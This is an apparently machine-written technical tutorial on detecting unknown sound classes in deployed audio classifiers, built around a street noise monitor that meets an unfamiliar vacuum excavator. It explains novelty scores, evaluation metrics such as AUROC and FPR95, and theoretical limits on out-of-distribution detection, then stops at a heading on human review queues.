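# Detecting Unknown Sound Classes in Deployed Audio Classifiers and Labelling Them with Human Reviewers

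## Why sound classifiers meet sounds they were not trained on

An audio classifier is a program that names the kinds of sound in a recording, such as a siren or a dog bark. Engineers build one by collecting recordings, having people label them from a fixed list of classes, and adjusting a neural network until its outputs match the labels. Cities use these classifiers to trace noise, and ecologists use them to survey birds and bats. The research project Sounds of New York City has run more than 50 street microphones since 2016 and recorded over 150 million ten-second clips. *SONYC-UST-V2* (Cartwright, Cramer and colleagues, 2020) describes the project's list of 23 detailed labels, which the team drew up with the city's environmental agency to cover frequent causes of noise complaints.

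Those 23 labels represent New Yorkers' noise complaints fairly well, but they are far from covering all the city's sounds. A longer list would also be incomplete. *Continual Learning for Acoustic Event Classification* (2025) notes that any object or living thing can make a sound, so the number of possible classes has no limit. This leads to two research problems. The first is open-set recognition, which means classifying the sounds on the list while rejecting the rest. The second is open-world learning, in which a person also labels the rejected sounds and engineers add the new classes to the model.

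As a running example, suppose a city puts a noise monitor on a street and trains its classifier on five classes: car horn, siren, dog bark, engine and jackhammer. Some months later, a contractor brings in a vacuum excavator, a truck that sucks soil out of a trench through a hose. The training set contains no recordings of this machine.

### From waveform to label

A microphone delivers a waveform, a long series of air-pressure measurements. *A Hierarchical Method for Environmental Sounds Recognition in Complex Acoustic Scenes* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a street-noise system in Tianjin that processes the waveform in fairly typical steps. The software converts the recording to 16,000 measurements a second and cuts it into 25-millisecond windows of 400 measurements each. For each window, it computes the energy in 80 frequency bands spaced on the mel scale, which roughly follows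 human pitch perception. Placed side by side, these columns of 80 numbers form a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other. A neural network passes the spectrogram through layers of filters and averages the result over time and frequency. This produces the embedding, here a list of 64 numbers that represents the whole clip.

The last layer turns the embedding into one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores a₁, a₂, … into probabilities:

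p(k) = exp(a(k)) / Σ exp(a(j)), summed over every class j on the list.

The system then picks the class with the highest probability. Suppose the excavator scores 2 for jackhammer, 1 for engine and 0 for the other three classes. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and three ones, which add up to 13.11, so jackhammer gets a probability of 0.56 and the monitor logs a jackhammer. Subtracting 10 from all five scores would not change that probability, because the common factor cancels. Softmax therefore shows how the listed classes compare with each other, but not how well any of them fits the sound. The five probabilities must add up to one, so the system cannot assign any probability to a sixth class.

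*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the underlying premise the closed-set assumption: the training and test data contain a fixed set of classes, and no other classes exist. Developers inherit this assumption from their tools and rarely believe it themselves. Those tools treat recognition as "selecting the most likely class from a closed set", as Bendale and Boult (2014) observed of computer vision in *Towards Open World Recognition*.

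Street sounds overlap, so many systems use multi-label classification, in which one clip can carry several labels. In *Multi-Label Open-Set Audio Classification*, Sridhar and Cartwright (2023) built such a model on embeddings from OpenL3, a pre-trained network. A sigmoid function gives each class its own score between 0 and 1, and the system usually reports every class that scores above a threshold. The scores don't have to add up to one, so an unfamiliar sound such as an excavator may leave them all below the threshold. The log then stays empty, as it would for a quiet street. Sridhar and Cartwright consider it possibly worse to mistake the sound for a known class than to report nothing.

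Developers can set a softmax classifier to withhold an answer when its top probability is low. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) points out that this reject option still relies on the closed-set assumption that every input belongs to a known class. It is meant to avoid mistaking one known class for another, and it does not ensure that a sound from an unknown class will get a low top probability.

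The Tianjin trial gives a rough idea of how often this matters on a real street. Li and colleagues drew 1,000 clips at random from nearly five months of monitoring at one site, set aside 212 as invalid because they held "unclassifiable noises", and scored the classifier on the other 788. It assigned 693 of those (87.9%) to the correct one of five broad categories. Many of the 212 may have been faint or hopelessly mixed rather than new classes of sound. But the paper describes no reject step in the live system, so such clips would still have received one of the five labels. Counting all 1,000 clips, the classifier labelled 69% correctly.

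Curated test sets have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Audio Diarization*, Werning and Haeb-Umbach (2026) listened again to several recordings from DESED, a standard collection of household sounds with ten labelled classes. About 30% of the recordings contained sounds that the labels did not cover, with an uncertainty of 14 percentage points either way because they checked so few.

### Four reasons a clip can look unusual

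Systems that try to detect unknown sounds compute a novelty score, which should be higher for unknown classes than for known ones. But a clip can differ from the training data for several distinct reasons, which require different responses.

The vacuum excavator is an unknown class. Someone should name it and, if it matters to the city, add it to the list.

If the city replaces the microphone, recordings of a familiar jackhammer will have a different timbre. This is domain shift, a change in recording conditions while the sound class stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes new categories from changed conditions in images, calling the first semantic shift and the second covariate shift. For a vision system trained on daytime images without bicycles, a bicycle is a semantic shift and a familiar object at night is a covariate shift.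 The two are independent, so one clip can show both, such as when a new microphone records a new type of machine.

Domain shift in audio has many causes. *Twelve quick tips for applying deep learning to animal sounds* (Ghani, Baier and colleagues, 2026) lists hardware, geography, the acoustic surroundings and change over time, and warns that a model trained on recordings with 48,000 samples a second may fail on a device that records 22,000. In *A microphone that can sort sounds and measure noise* (Mathisen, 2026), Femke Gelderblom of SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute that helped to develop a noise meter for construction sites, says that the same source heard from farther away can quickly confuse a model. When a model fails to recognise jackhammers for one of these reasons, the remedy is to collect recordings of jackhammers under the new conditions, because adding a class called "jackhammer,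 new microphone" would only make the list of classes worse.

A known class can also look unfamiliar when the equipment has not changed, because the example is rare or faint. Gelderblom gives the example of two excavators running at different engine speeds, which a person recognises at once as the same kind of machine but a model has to learn to group together. Faint sounds are harder because people struggle to identify them too. Cartwright and colleagues let their volunteers choose a broad label such as "Other/unknown engine" when they could not settle the details. "Unknown" in that label means the listener was unsure about a familiar category, so counting it as a new class would be a mistake. Agreement between the volunteers was only 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A faint clip is therefore probably a poor choice to send to a reviewer, because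 its novelty score may be high and the reviewer may be no better able than the model to identify it.

Last, a machine whose normal sound is known can develop a fault. When a bearing in a ventilation fan starts to grind, the source is still the same fan, and the useful response is to send a mechanic. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) sorts related research problems partly by whether the shift is covariate or semantic. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) places anomaly detection under both, with "sensory" anomalies under covariate shift and "semantic" ones under semantic shift. A grinding bearing could arguably go in either category. Anomaly detectors also tend to group all departures from normal into a single class, as Werning and Haeb-Umbach note, so a good score on a test of anomalous machine sounds is weak evidence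 that a system can pick out a new kind of machine.

### Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and prompts

The engineers behind the street monitor can predict some of the sounds they will want it to ignore, such as wind and helicopters. They can record both and train the model to reject them. This makes wind and helicopters known unknowns, which are classes that are not on the model's list but do appear in its training data. Ghani and colleagues recommend this approach for wildlife work, training the model to reject wind, rain and species outside the study. The vacuum excavator is an unknown unknown because it first appears when the system is in use. Geng and colleagues adapted these terms from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary. The distinction matters when interpreting results. A system that rejects helicopters after training on them has done ordinary classification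 with an extra class called "other", so its success is weak evidence that it would also reject the excavator.

Geng and colleagues also allow for classes that have no recordings but do have some description, such as a text. Open-vocabulary sound detection uses such descriptions. A user types "dog barks", or plays an example, and a model trained on audio and language together returns the moments that match. For many purposes this removes the need for a closed list of classes, but Werning and Haeb-Umbach point out that the user must already know what to look for. The city can search for "vacuum excavator" only once somebody suspects there is one on the street. Few-shot learning, in which a model learns a class from a handful of labelled examples, has a similar limit, because somebody has to supply the examples. An operator could catch more sounds by running thousands of prompts over every clip,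 but a sound that matches none of them would still go unreported.

### The loop written out

*Towards Open World Sound Event Detection* (Pham, Le and Le, 2026), which presents a detector for overlapping events, describes the whole cycle for sound. It takes the scheme from work on images, chiefly *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021). The cycle runs as follows.

1. At time t the known set is K(t) = {1, 2, …, C}. For the street monitor, C = 5.
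2. Every other class that might turn up belongs to the unknown set U = {C+1, C+2, …}, which has no last member.
3. The model f(t) gives each sound it detects either a label from K(t) or the label 0, meaning "unknown".
4. A person reviews the flagged inputs, those with label 0, names n new classes among them and supplies labelled examples.
5. The known set becomes K(t+1) = K(t) ∪ {C+1, …, C+n}. Engineers update f(t) to f(t+1) without retraining from scratch, keeping only a small part of the old data, and the cycle starts again.

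If the reviewer names only the vacuum excavator, n = 1 and the monitor has six classes. Open-set recognition ends at step 3. Class-incremental learning, the study of how to add classes to a trained model in stages, normally begins with step 5 and assumes the labelled examples already exist. Bendale and Boult, who first defined the open-world problem formally, required a system to have all three parts: a recognition function with a novelty detector, a labelling process, and a learning function that adds the new classes.

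The notation leaves out some practical problems. It tracks only classes, so it has no symbol for the jackhammer recorded on the new microphone. If the model labels that clip 0, the reviewer has to return it to class 5, and the formulas don't include the reviewer's time. Pham and colleagues call the reviewer an "oracle", a standard term for a source of correct labels, but the extent of the New York volunteers' disagreement suggests that reviewers are not always correct. The value of n is also a choice. In the version for images, the person selects the classes of interest from a potentially large number of unknowns, so a street could produce forty new sounds and the city might want only two of them.

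### AUROC, FPR95 and openness

Tests of novelty scores often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen clip from an unknown class scores higher than a randomly chosen clip from a known class. Suppose three unknown clips get novelty scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four known clips get 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The unknown clip scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs of one unknown and one known clip, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

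AUROC describes the ranking over all possible thresholds, but a deployed monitor has to use one. FPR95 is the share of known inputs flagged by mistake when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown inputs. With three unknown clips, catching 95% means catching all three, so the threshold must drop to 0.4. One of the four known clips scores above that, so FPR95 is 25%. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors attached to reinforcement-learning agents, uses this convention and notes that an uninformative detector has an FPR95 of about 95%.

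Many papers swap the roles and count known inputs as the positives. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) does this, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does. FPR95 then means the share of unknown inputs that pass as known when the system accepts 95% of the known ones. On the seven clips above, accepting all four known clips means accepting every score up to 0.7, which lets in two of the three unknown clips, so the same scores now give an FPR95 of 67%. An FPR95 figure is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which class counts as positive. AUROC does not change under the swap, provided the score also changes sign.

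Openness describes the test rather than the detector. Geng and colleagues define it as

openness = 1 − √(2 × C_train / (C_train + C_test)),

where C_train is the number of classes in training and C_test the number in testing. They revised an older formula that also counted the classes to be recognised and could go negative: with 3 classes to recognise, 10 in training and 15 in testing, it gives about −0.05.

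Sridhar and Cartwright used 89 classes in all and, in their harder setting, trained on 54 of them. The openness is therefore 1 − √(2 × 54 / (54 + 89)), or about 0.13. That seems small for a test in which 35 of the 89 classes never occurred in training. Known unknowns count towards C_train, so openness fell to 0.05 when the same team moved 18 more classes into training as examples to reject.

The formula also does not account for how often the unknown classes occur or how closely they resemble the known ones. For the street monitor, openness is 0.05 if the excavator is the only unknown class. But nobody can count all the classes a street will produce, and openness approaches 1 as C_test grows without limit, regardless of the number of training classes.

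## How novelty scores are computed, and what theory says about them

The training data contain no unknown unknowns, so every novelty score depends on a guess about how such sounds will differ from the known ones. Developers can compute a score from the classifier's output, from the embedding just before it, or from a separate model of the known sounds. Researchers developed most of these scores on photographs, and most of the figures below come from image tests.

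### Scores from the output layer

The simplest score is one minus the top softmax probability:

s(x) = 1 − max p(k).

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the classifier's top class probability as a baseline novelty score. The method assumes that a classifier spreads its probability over several classes when a sound is unfamiliar, but the paper also warned that the top probability is a misleading measure of confidence on its own. Jleed (2022), in *Audio Recognition in Incremental Open-set Environments*, describes how a sound can lie far from everything in the training set and still get a high probability.

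This happens because the last layer computes the class scores that enter softmax, called logits, as weighted sums of the numbers in the embedding, plus a constant for each class. Ignoring the constants, doubling the embedding's length without changing its direction doubles every logit. Logits of (6, 3, 3) give a top probability of 0.91, and doubling them to (12, 6, 6) raises it to 0.995. The classifier can therefore grow more certain as a clip moves away from the training data.

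Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a different score, which they call energy:

E(x) = −T × log Σ exp(a(k)/T),

where a(k) is the logit of class k and T is a temperature, set to 1 here. The name comes from physics, where the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−energy). If each class has energy −a(k), that rule is the softmax formula, and E(x) is minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. A higher energy means a more novel input.

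Suppose a three-class model gives one clip the logits (6, 3, 3) and another (2, −1, −1). The second set is the first with 4 subtracted throughout, so both clips get a top probability of 0.91. But the logarithm of the summed exponentials is 6.09 for the first clip and 2.09 for the second, so the second has the higher energy. The first clip matches one class strongly and the second matches nothing well. Softmax cancels that difference, as this identity shows:

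log max p(k) = max a(k) − log Σ exp(a(k)).

The top logit minus the log-sum is 6 − 6.09 for the first clip and 2 − 2.09 for the second, which is −0.09 in both cases. Familiar inputs tend to have a large top logit and a large log-sum, so the subtraction removes much of the evidence that an input is familiar.

Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of training examples, which would make the log-sum a measure of familiarity. A short calculation partly supports them. If the logits could move freely, one training step on an example of class y would raise the log-sum, and so lower the energy, in proportion to Σ p(j) × (p(y) − p(j)), summed over the other classes. This sum is positive whenever the classifier already ranks y first. But this is only a tendency, because adding any constant to all the logits of a clip leaves the training loss unchanged, so the loss does not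 tie energy to how common a sound is. Energy also has the same weakness to long embeddings. The logits (12, 6, 6) have a log-sum of 12.00, which makes the distant clip look more familiar than the first one.

Switching from softmax to energy scores helped on average in Liu and colleagues' tests. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on six sets of unfamiliar images. Like the other image researchers cited below, they count known inputs as positives, so FPR95 is the share of unknown images that pass as known. Average FPR95 fell from 51% with softmax to 33% with energy. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9 to 91.9 on a scale of 100, and softmax had the higher AUROC on two of the six sets.

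Another rule uses the largest logit alone, which separates the two clips in the example, 6 against 2. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that this ignores the other classes, and they propose the average gap between the top logit and the rest. They base this on image models, where known inputs tend to have one high logit and low others, while unknown inputs have a flatter profile. In the example the gap is 3 for both clips, so this score, like softmax, does not separate them. Liang and colleagues prove that their score beats softmax when the softmax temperature is above 2(K − 1) for K classes. For a five-class street monitor that means a temperature above 8, so the proof does not cover the ordinary softmax score.

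### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduces OpenMax, a method designed to reject unknown classes and not only uncertain predictions. OpenMax adds an "unknown" class to the output and calculates that class's score from distances.

1. For each known class, average the logit vectors of the training examples that the network classified correctly. This gives a mean vector for the class.
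2. Measure how far each of those examples lies from the mean, and keep only the largest distances. Bendale and Boult kept 20.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to these extremes. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests this shape. The result is a function F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ), which rises towards 1 as the distance d exceeds what is normal for the class. The fit supplies τ, λ and κ.
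4. For a new input, take the α classes with the highest logits. Multiply the logit of the class in rank i by ω(i) = 1 − ((α − i)/α) × F(d(i)), where d(i) is the distance to that class's mean.
5. Add up everything that step 4 removed and make the total the logit of the unknown class. Then apply softmax to all the classes, including the new one.

(The weight formula printed in the paper has 1 − F where F should be, which would leave the most distant inputs untouched. The version above follows the paper's description in words.)

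The vacuum excavator clip had logits of 2 for jackhammer, 1 for engine and 0 for the other three classes. Suppose α = 5 and the clip lies far from the means of both jackhammer and engine, with F = 0.95 for jackhammer and 0.90 for engine. The weights are then 0.24 and 0.46, which reduce the two logits to 0.48 and 0.46. The amounts removed are added to give the unknown class a logit of 1.52 + 0.54 = 2.06. After softmax, the unknown class has a probability of 0.56, and the probability of jackhammer falls from 0.56 to 0.12.

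OpenMax assumes that one mean describes each class and that the training examples farthest from that mean show where the class ends. The first assumption fails when an unknown class closely resembles a known one. Bendale and Boult concede that an unfamiliar kind of shark may produce logits too similar to those of a known shark, so they also reject any input whose top probability is low. The second assumption requires many training examples per class. Their classes had about 1,000 or more training images each, so the 20 largest distances were roughly the outermost 2%. In a sound class with 50 clips, the 20 largest distances would be 40% of the class, too large a share to represent its extremes. Bendale and Boult also tuned the settings with a sample of unknown images, which a city may not have. *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) drops the class means and distances and fits the Weibull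 model to the logits directly.

Overlapping sounds cause another problem. Sridhar and Cartwright adapted the softmax rule to multi-label clips by flagging a clip when its highest sigmoid score falls below a threshold. If a siren passes while the excavator is running, the siren's score will be high and the rule will probably classify the whole clip as known. The rule will also flag silence on a quiet street, because every score is low.

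### Distances in the embedding

Scores from the embedding measure how far a new clip lies from the training clips. Write z for the embedding of the new clip. The cheapest version uses the mean embedding μ(c) of each class c:

s(x) = min over c of ‖z − μ(c)‖.

Scoring a sound by its distance from the class mean needs few examples, because the estimated mean stabilizes quickly as examples are added. The method assumes that each class forms one round cluster. Suppose the siren class contains wailing and yelping sirens, with embeddings near −3 and +3 on some axis. Their mean is 0, so an unknown sound with an embedding at 0 gets the lowest possible novelty score, even though there are no sirens there.

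*Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues, 2025) converts an animal photograph's distances from the class means into class probabilities and compares these with the classifier's own. The photograph counts as familiar if the two sets of probabilities agree and each is concentrated on a few classes.

The Mahalanobis distance corrects for clusters that are wider in some directions than in others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model each class as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of points, with its own mean and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share:

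s(x) = min over c of (z − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ(c)).

If the training clips have a variance of 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another, a clip 2 units from the mean gets a score of 2²/4 = 1 if it lies along the first axis and 2²/0.25 = 16 if it lies along the second.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by its link to softmax. Under Bayes' rule, Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. Expanding the formula above produces a term zᵀΣ⁻¹z that is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The Mahalanobis score keeps this term, which carries much of the information about how far the clip is from all the data. However, many other distributions also lead to softmax probabilities, so a working softmax classifier does not imply Gaussian embeddings. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution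 Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical normality test on each class's embeddings in an image model, and the embeddings failed it.

The covariance matrix is also the hardest part to estimate well from scarce data. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives this as the reason for sharing one matrix among the classes. Suppose a city using the Tianjin system, whose embedding has 64 numbers, has 50 clips of each of five classes. A matrix estimated from one class has no inverse, because 50 points cannot vary in 64 independent directions. Pooling all 250 clips gives a matrix that can be inverted, though the inverse is unreliable. Sridhar and Cartwright's OpenL3 embeddings have 6,144 numbers, so even a shared matrix would need more than 6,000 clips unless the developers first shrink the embedding or simplify the matrix.

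Much of the Mahalanobis score's reported performance comes from additions to the basic formula. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and photographs of house numbers as the unknown ones, Lee and colleagues measured an AUROC of 89.9 for softmax and 93.9 for the plain Mahalanobis score. The latter rose to 99.1 when they shifted each input slightly towards its nearest class and combined distances from several layers of the network. Early layers often gave better scores than the last one. In a street monitor, early layers may help detect new sounds but also cause false alarms when a microphone is replaced, because they probably respond strongly to timbre, which changes in both cases.

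Sun and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption altogether. They scale every embedding to length 1, sort the training embeddings by distance from the new one, and use the distance to the k-th nearest:

s(x) = ‖z − z(k)‖.

The score assumes only that known inputs fall where training examples are dense. It works for the two kinds of siren because a sound at 0 is 3 units from its nearest neighbours. However, it depends on the choice of k. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. If a city has only 20 recordings of sirens, the 50th neighbour of a siren must belong to another class, and every siren will look novel. A smaller k avoids this but makes the score sensitive to individual odd or mislabelled recordings.

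On the same CIFAR-10 network, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 98.6 on one set of unknown images and 69.6 on another. The nearest-neighbour score had a lower AUROC than Mahalanobis on two of the five sets, but stayed between 89.9 and 96.8 on all five. This consistency is a better reason to use it than its average AUROC, because nobody knows which set the unknown sounds on a street will resemble.

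All these distances can miss a short unknown sound if the system averages the embedding over time, as the Tianjin classifier does. A two-second noise in a ten-second clip contributes only a fifth of the average. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which each known sequence has one point near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and each unknown sequence has points near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Every sequence averages to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate known from unknown. The paper's method learns which parts of a sequence to weight. On text summaries, it cut the mean FPR95 to 4.7%, from 39.7% for the Mahalanobis distance between averages. *AP-OOD* reports no tests on sound, but averaging works the same way there.

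### One-class models

A developer can also ignore the class labels and model all known sounds together. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input x through a narrow middle layer and tries to rebuild it as x̂. The novelty score is the rebuilding error:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖².

Using reconstruction error as a novelty score assumes that a network trained on known sounds will reconstruct only those sounds well. But the network may learn to copy spectrograms in general, and then it will reconstruct the excavator well too. A steady hum is easy to reconstruct even if it is new, while a familiar but complicated sound may have a large error.

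Kwiatkowska, Kalinowski and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification*, make copying harder by also giving the autoencoder a class label. They train it to rebuild a recording when the label is right and to produce silence when the label is wrong. In use, the classifier supplies the label, and a large reconstruction error means "unknown". This method beat softmax and OpenMax in their test on recordings of places such as metro stations. However, a known sound with the wrong predicted label also gets a large error, so the reviewer will receive some known sounds that the classifier mislabelled.

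Support vector data description draws the smallest sphere that holds most of the training data. With centre c and radius R, it solves

minimise R² + C × Σ ξ(i), subject to ‖z(i) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξ(i) and ξ(i) ≥ 0.

Each ξ(i) allows one training clip to lie outside the sphere, and C sets the penalty for doing so. The novelty score is ‖z − c‖² − R², which is positive outside the sphere. A single sphere suits a single kind of sound, such as one healthy fan. A sphere around five separate clusters of street sounds would also enclose the empty space between them, and an excavator clip that fell there would be classified as known. The deep version trains the network to map the data close to the centre. It needs safeguards, because a network that maps every input to c fits the training data perfectly but cannot detect new sounds.

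### Training that leaves room for unknowns

Ordinary classifier training only has to place each clip on the correct side of the boundaries between classes, so the known classes can fill the whole embedding space and leave no empty region for unknown sounds. *Open set classification of sound event* (You, Wu and Lee, 2024) adds two losses to make the known classes compact.

Centre loss penalises the distance between each embedding and the centre c(y) of its class:

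L = ½ × Σ ‖z(i) − c(y(i))‖².

Developers add it to the usual classification loss, because on its own it would let all the centres collapse to one point. Supervised contrastive loss works on pairs. For a clip i and another clip p of the same class, with embeddings of length 1, it is

L(i, p) = −log [ exp(z(i)·z(p)/τ) / Σ exp(z(i)·z(a)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over every other clip a in the training batch and τ is a temperature. In training, the loss is averaged over all same-class partners. Suppose τ = 0.1, the partner has a similarity of 0.9, and the batch contains one clip of another class. If that clip has a similarity of 0.8, the loss is 0.31, and if training pushes it down to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.02.

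With this loss, the average FPR95 of Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score fell from 29% to 11%. Part of the gain may come from longer training, since they trained the contrastive network for 500 passes through the data and the ordinary one for 100. Compactness can also make unknown sounds harder to detect, because a network that learns to discard all differences among jackhammers may also discard the differences that set an excavator apart, and then place the excavator in the middle of the tight jackhammer cluster. Neither loss gives the network any information about sounds outside the list.

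Known unknowns do give it some. Besides training an extra "other" class, developers can use outlier exposure, which trains the network to spread its softmax probability evenly over the known classes whenever it hears a reject example. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) contrasts this with energy-based training, which acts on the novelty score directly. Liu and colleagues choose two limits, m_in and m_out, and add

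L = mean of max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + mean of max(0, m_out − E(x_out))².

The first term penalises known examples whose energy is too high, and the second penalises reject examples whose energy is too low. Using both terms reduced average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 33% to 3%, compared with 9% for outlier exposure.

However, their reject examples came from a collection of 80 million web images, which is so broad that it probably contains pictures much like the test unknowns. Audio teams seldom have an equivalent collection. Kwiatkowska and colleagues found no clear gain from training with a limited set of unknown scenes. Hofmann and colleagues point out that machine faults are too rare for anyone to collect a large and varied set.

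### Open space risk

Bendale and Boult build on a measure by Scheirer and colleagues called open space risk. It describes how much of the territory that a classifier claims for its known classes lies far from any training example. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier accepts an input as known and 0 where it rejects it. Let S be a large ball around all the data, and let O be the part of S that is far from every training example. Then

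R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

Scheirer and colleagues' recipe is to minimise this together with the ordinary error on the training data, with a weight to balance the two.

Suppose that all training clips lie between −1 and 1 on a line and that S runs from −10 to 10. A classifier that accepts everything above 0 covers 10 units, 9 of them in open space, so its risk is 0.9. One that accepts the range from −1.5 to 1.5 covers 3 units, 1 of them in open space, so its risk is 0.33. As S grows, the first classifier's risk approaches 1, while the second's stays at 0.33.

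Softmax with a threshold behaves like the first classifier because its region of high probability extends without limit. Energy behaves the same way, as the doubled logits showed. The distance to the nearest class mean and the Mahalanobis distance accept only bounded regions around the training data. Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax also limits the risk, provided that it measures distance between logit vectors. For the nearest-neighbour score, Sun and colleagues scale embeddings to length 1, so two clips whose embeddings point in the same direction get the same score, however far apart they were before scaling. In the original space, the score therefore accepts an unbounded cone. For this reason, Bendale and Boult reject pure cosine distance, which compares only directions.

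Yet the nearest-neighbour score did well in Sun and colleagues' tests, which suggests that a bound on open space risk matters less than one might think. Open space risk measures volume, and unknown sounds do not necessarily fall within that volume. The developer must also choose the space and distance used to measure it. If the network maps the excavator into the jackhammer cluster, a classifier with zero open space risk will still log it as a jackhammer.

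### What a detector can learn from known sounds alone

The learnability results ask whether any method could work in general. Fang and colleagues published the first of them at a conference in 2022, and Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended them. The learner receives n examples from a distribution of known inputs and nothing else. Its detector then faces a mixture in which a share α of the inputs comes from an unknown distribution. The risk is

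R = (1 − α) × R_in + α × R_out,

where R_in is the average error on known inputs and R_out the error on unknown ones. Detection is learnable over a family of possible worlds if some algorithm's risk approaches the best achievable risk as n grows, at a rate that holds for every world in the family.

No algorithm achieves this over the family of all possible worlds, because known and unknown sounds can overlap. Suppose an excavator sounded exactly like a jackhammer. If excavators made up 10% of the clips, the best policy would be to accept everything, and if they made up 90%, it would be to reject everything. The risk would be 0.1 in each case. The training data look the same in both cases, so the algorithm must choose one policy for both, and it will be badly wrong in at least one of them. Fang and colleagues prove a matching result for AUROC, so the failure is not only due to a badly set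 threshold.

Detection is not always possible, even when known and unknown sounds never coincide. Fang and colleagues show that it still fails for classifiers of limited complexity, the kind for which ordinary classification is learnable. They had conjectured that limited complexity would be enough if the family of classifiers also contained a perfect detector for every world. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproved this with a simple family in which each detector accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one, which is the unknown. A finite sample of known numbers leaves infinitely many candidates for the unknown, and the learner has no way to pick the right one.

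They also show that, even without overlap, no learning rule can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α) in every world, where α is the fraction of clips that are unknown. If 10% of clips are unknown, that floor is 0.09, while a system that accepts every clip has a risk of 0.10. In the worst case, even the best detector could barely reduce the risk.

Guarantees are possible again if the learner can assume something about the unknown inputs. The most useful assumption is that a gap of at least τ separates every unknown input from every known one, and that the developer knows τ. Garov and Chaudhuri's learner draws a ball of radius τ around each training example and rejects any input outside all the balls. No unknown input can be inside a ball, so the only errors are false alarms on known inputs, which become rarer as training examples fill the space. Fang and colleagues also show that the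 nearest-neighbour detector converges to the best result if there is a gap and the input space is closed and bounded.

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish uniform learnability, where a developer can state in advance how many examples will suffice for a given error, from non-uniform learnability, where the learner eventually succeeds but nobody can say when. A gap alone guarantees only non-uniform learnability. Adding a known limit on how widely the known inputs spread makes it uniform, but the number of examples needed can be enormous. If known clips filled all 64 dimensions of an embedding, halving τ would multiply the number of balls needed to cover them by roughly 2⁶⁴. Real embeddings probably occupy far fewer dimensions, which may be why nearest-neighbour methods work.

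Other assumptions can replace the gap. Detection is learnable if the density of known inputs, or of unknown ones, changes smoothly at a known rate. It is also learnable if the known inputs have a density and fill a convex region, one without dents or holes. The learner then accepts everything inside the smallest convex shape around the training examples. Five separate clusters of street sounds don't form a convex region, so the convex result is of little use to the monitor.

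All of these guarantees assume that known inputs keep the distribution they had in training. A new microphone breaks that assumption. Jackhammers recorded with it may fall outside every ball, and the detector would then flag them as unknown. None of the formulas in this section distinguishes a new class from new recording conditions.

### Choosing a score before the unknowns arrive

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere, so a good result on one set of unknowns is limited evidence about another. In Huo and colleagues' comparison, PostMax had the highest AUROC with a classifier of African animals, 94.2, but only 80.6 with a classifier of Swedish ones. Plain softmax had 93.1 and 91.2 with the same two classifiers. Some novelty scores can still be better than others in practice, because the theorems concern the worst possible unknowns.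 Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods succeed because real data are easier than that.

A developer therefore has to choose a score whose assumptions fit the known sounds. With a few dozen clips per class, energy works well because it estimates nothing beyond the classifier, and distance to the class mean needs only an average. A shared covariance becomes reasonable when the clips far outnumber the dimensions of the embedding. Nearest neighbours suit large classes that contain several distinct kinds of sound. Using one score from the output and one from the embedding probably makes sense, since energy can miss an unknown sound whose embedding has a large norm, and distance to the class mean can miss one that falls in the empty region between two clusters.

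The city could also test the scores on known classes. It could remove jackhammers from the training set, retrain, and see which scores flag them, then do the same with sirens. Jackhammers would test how well a score detects a new sound that resembles a known one, since they sound fairly similar to engines, while sirens sound much less like anything else on the list. Given the theorems about worst cases, the preferable score is the one that does best in its worst trial, even if another has a better average.

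## From score to review queue: thresholds, rare events and reviewer time

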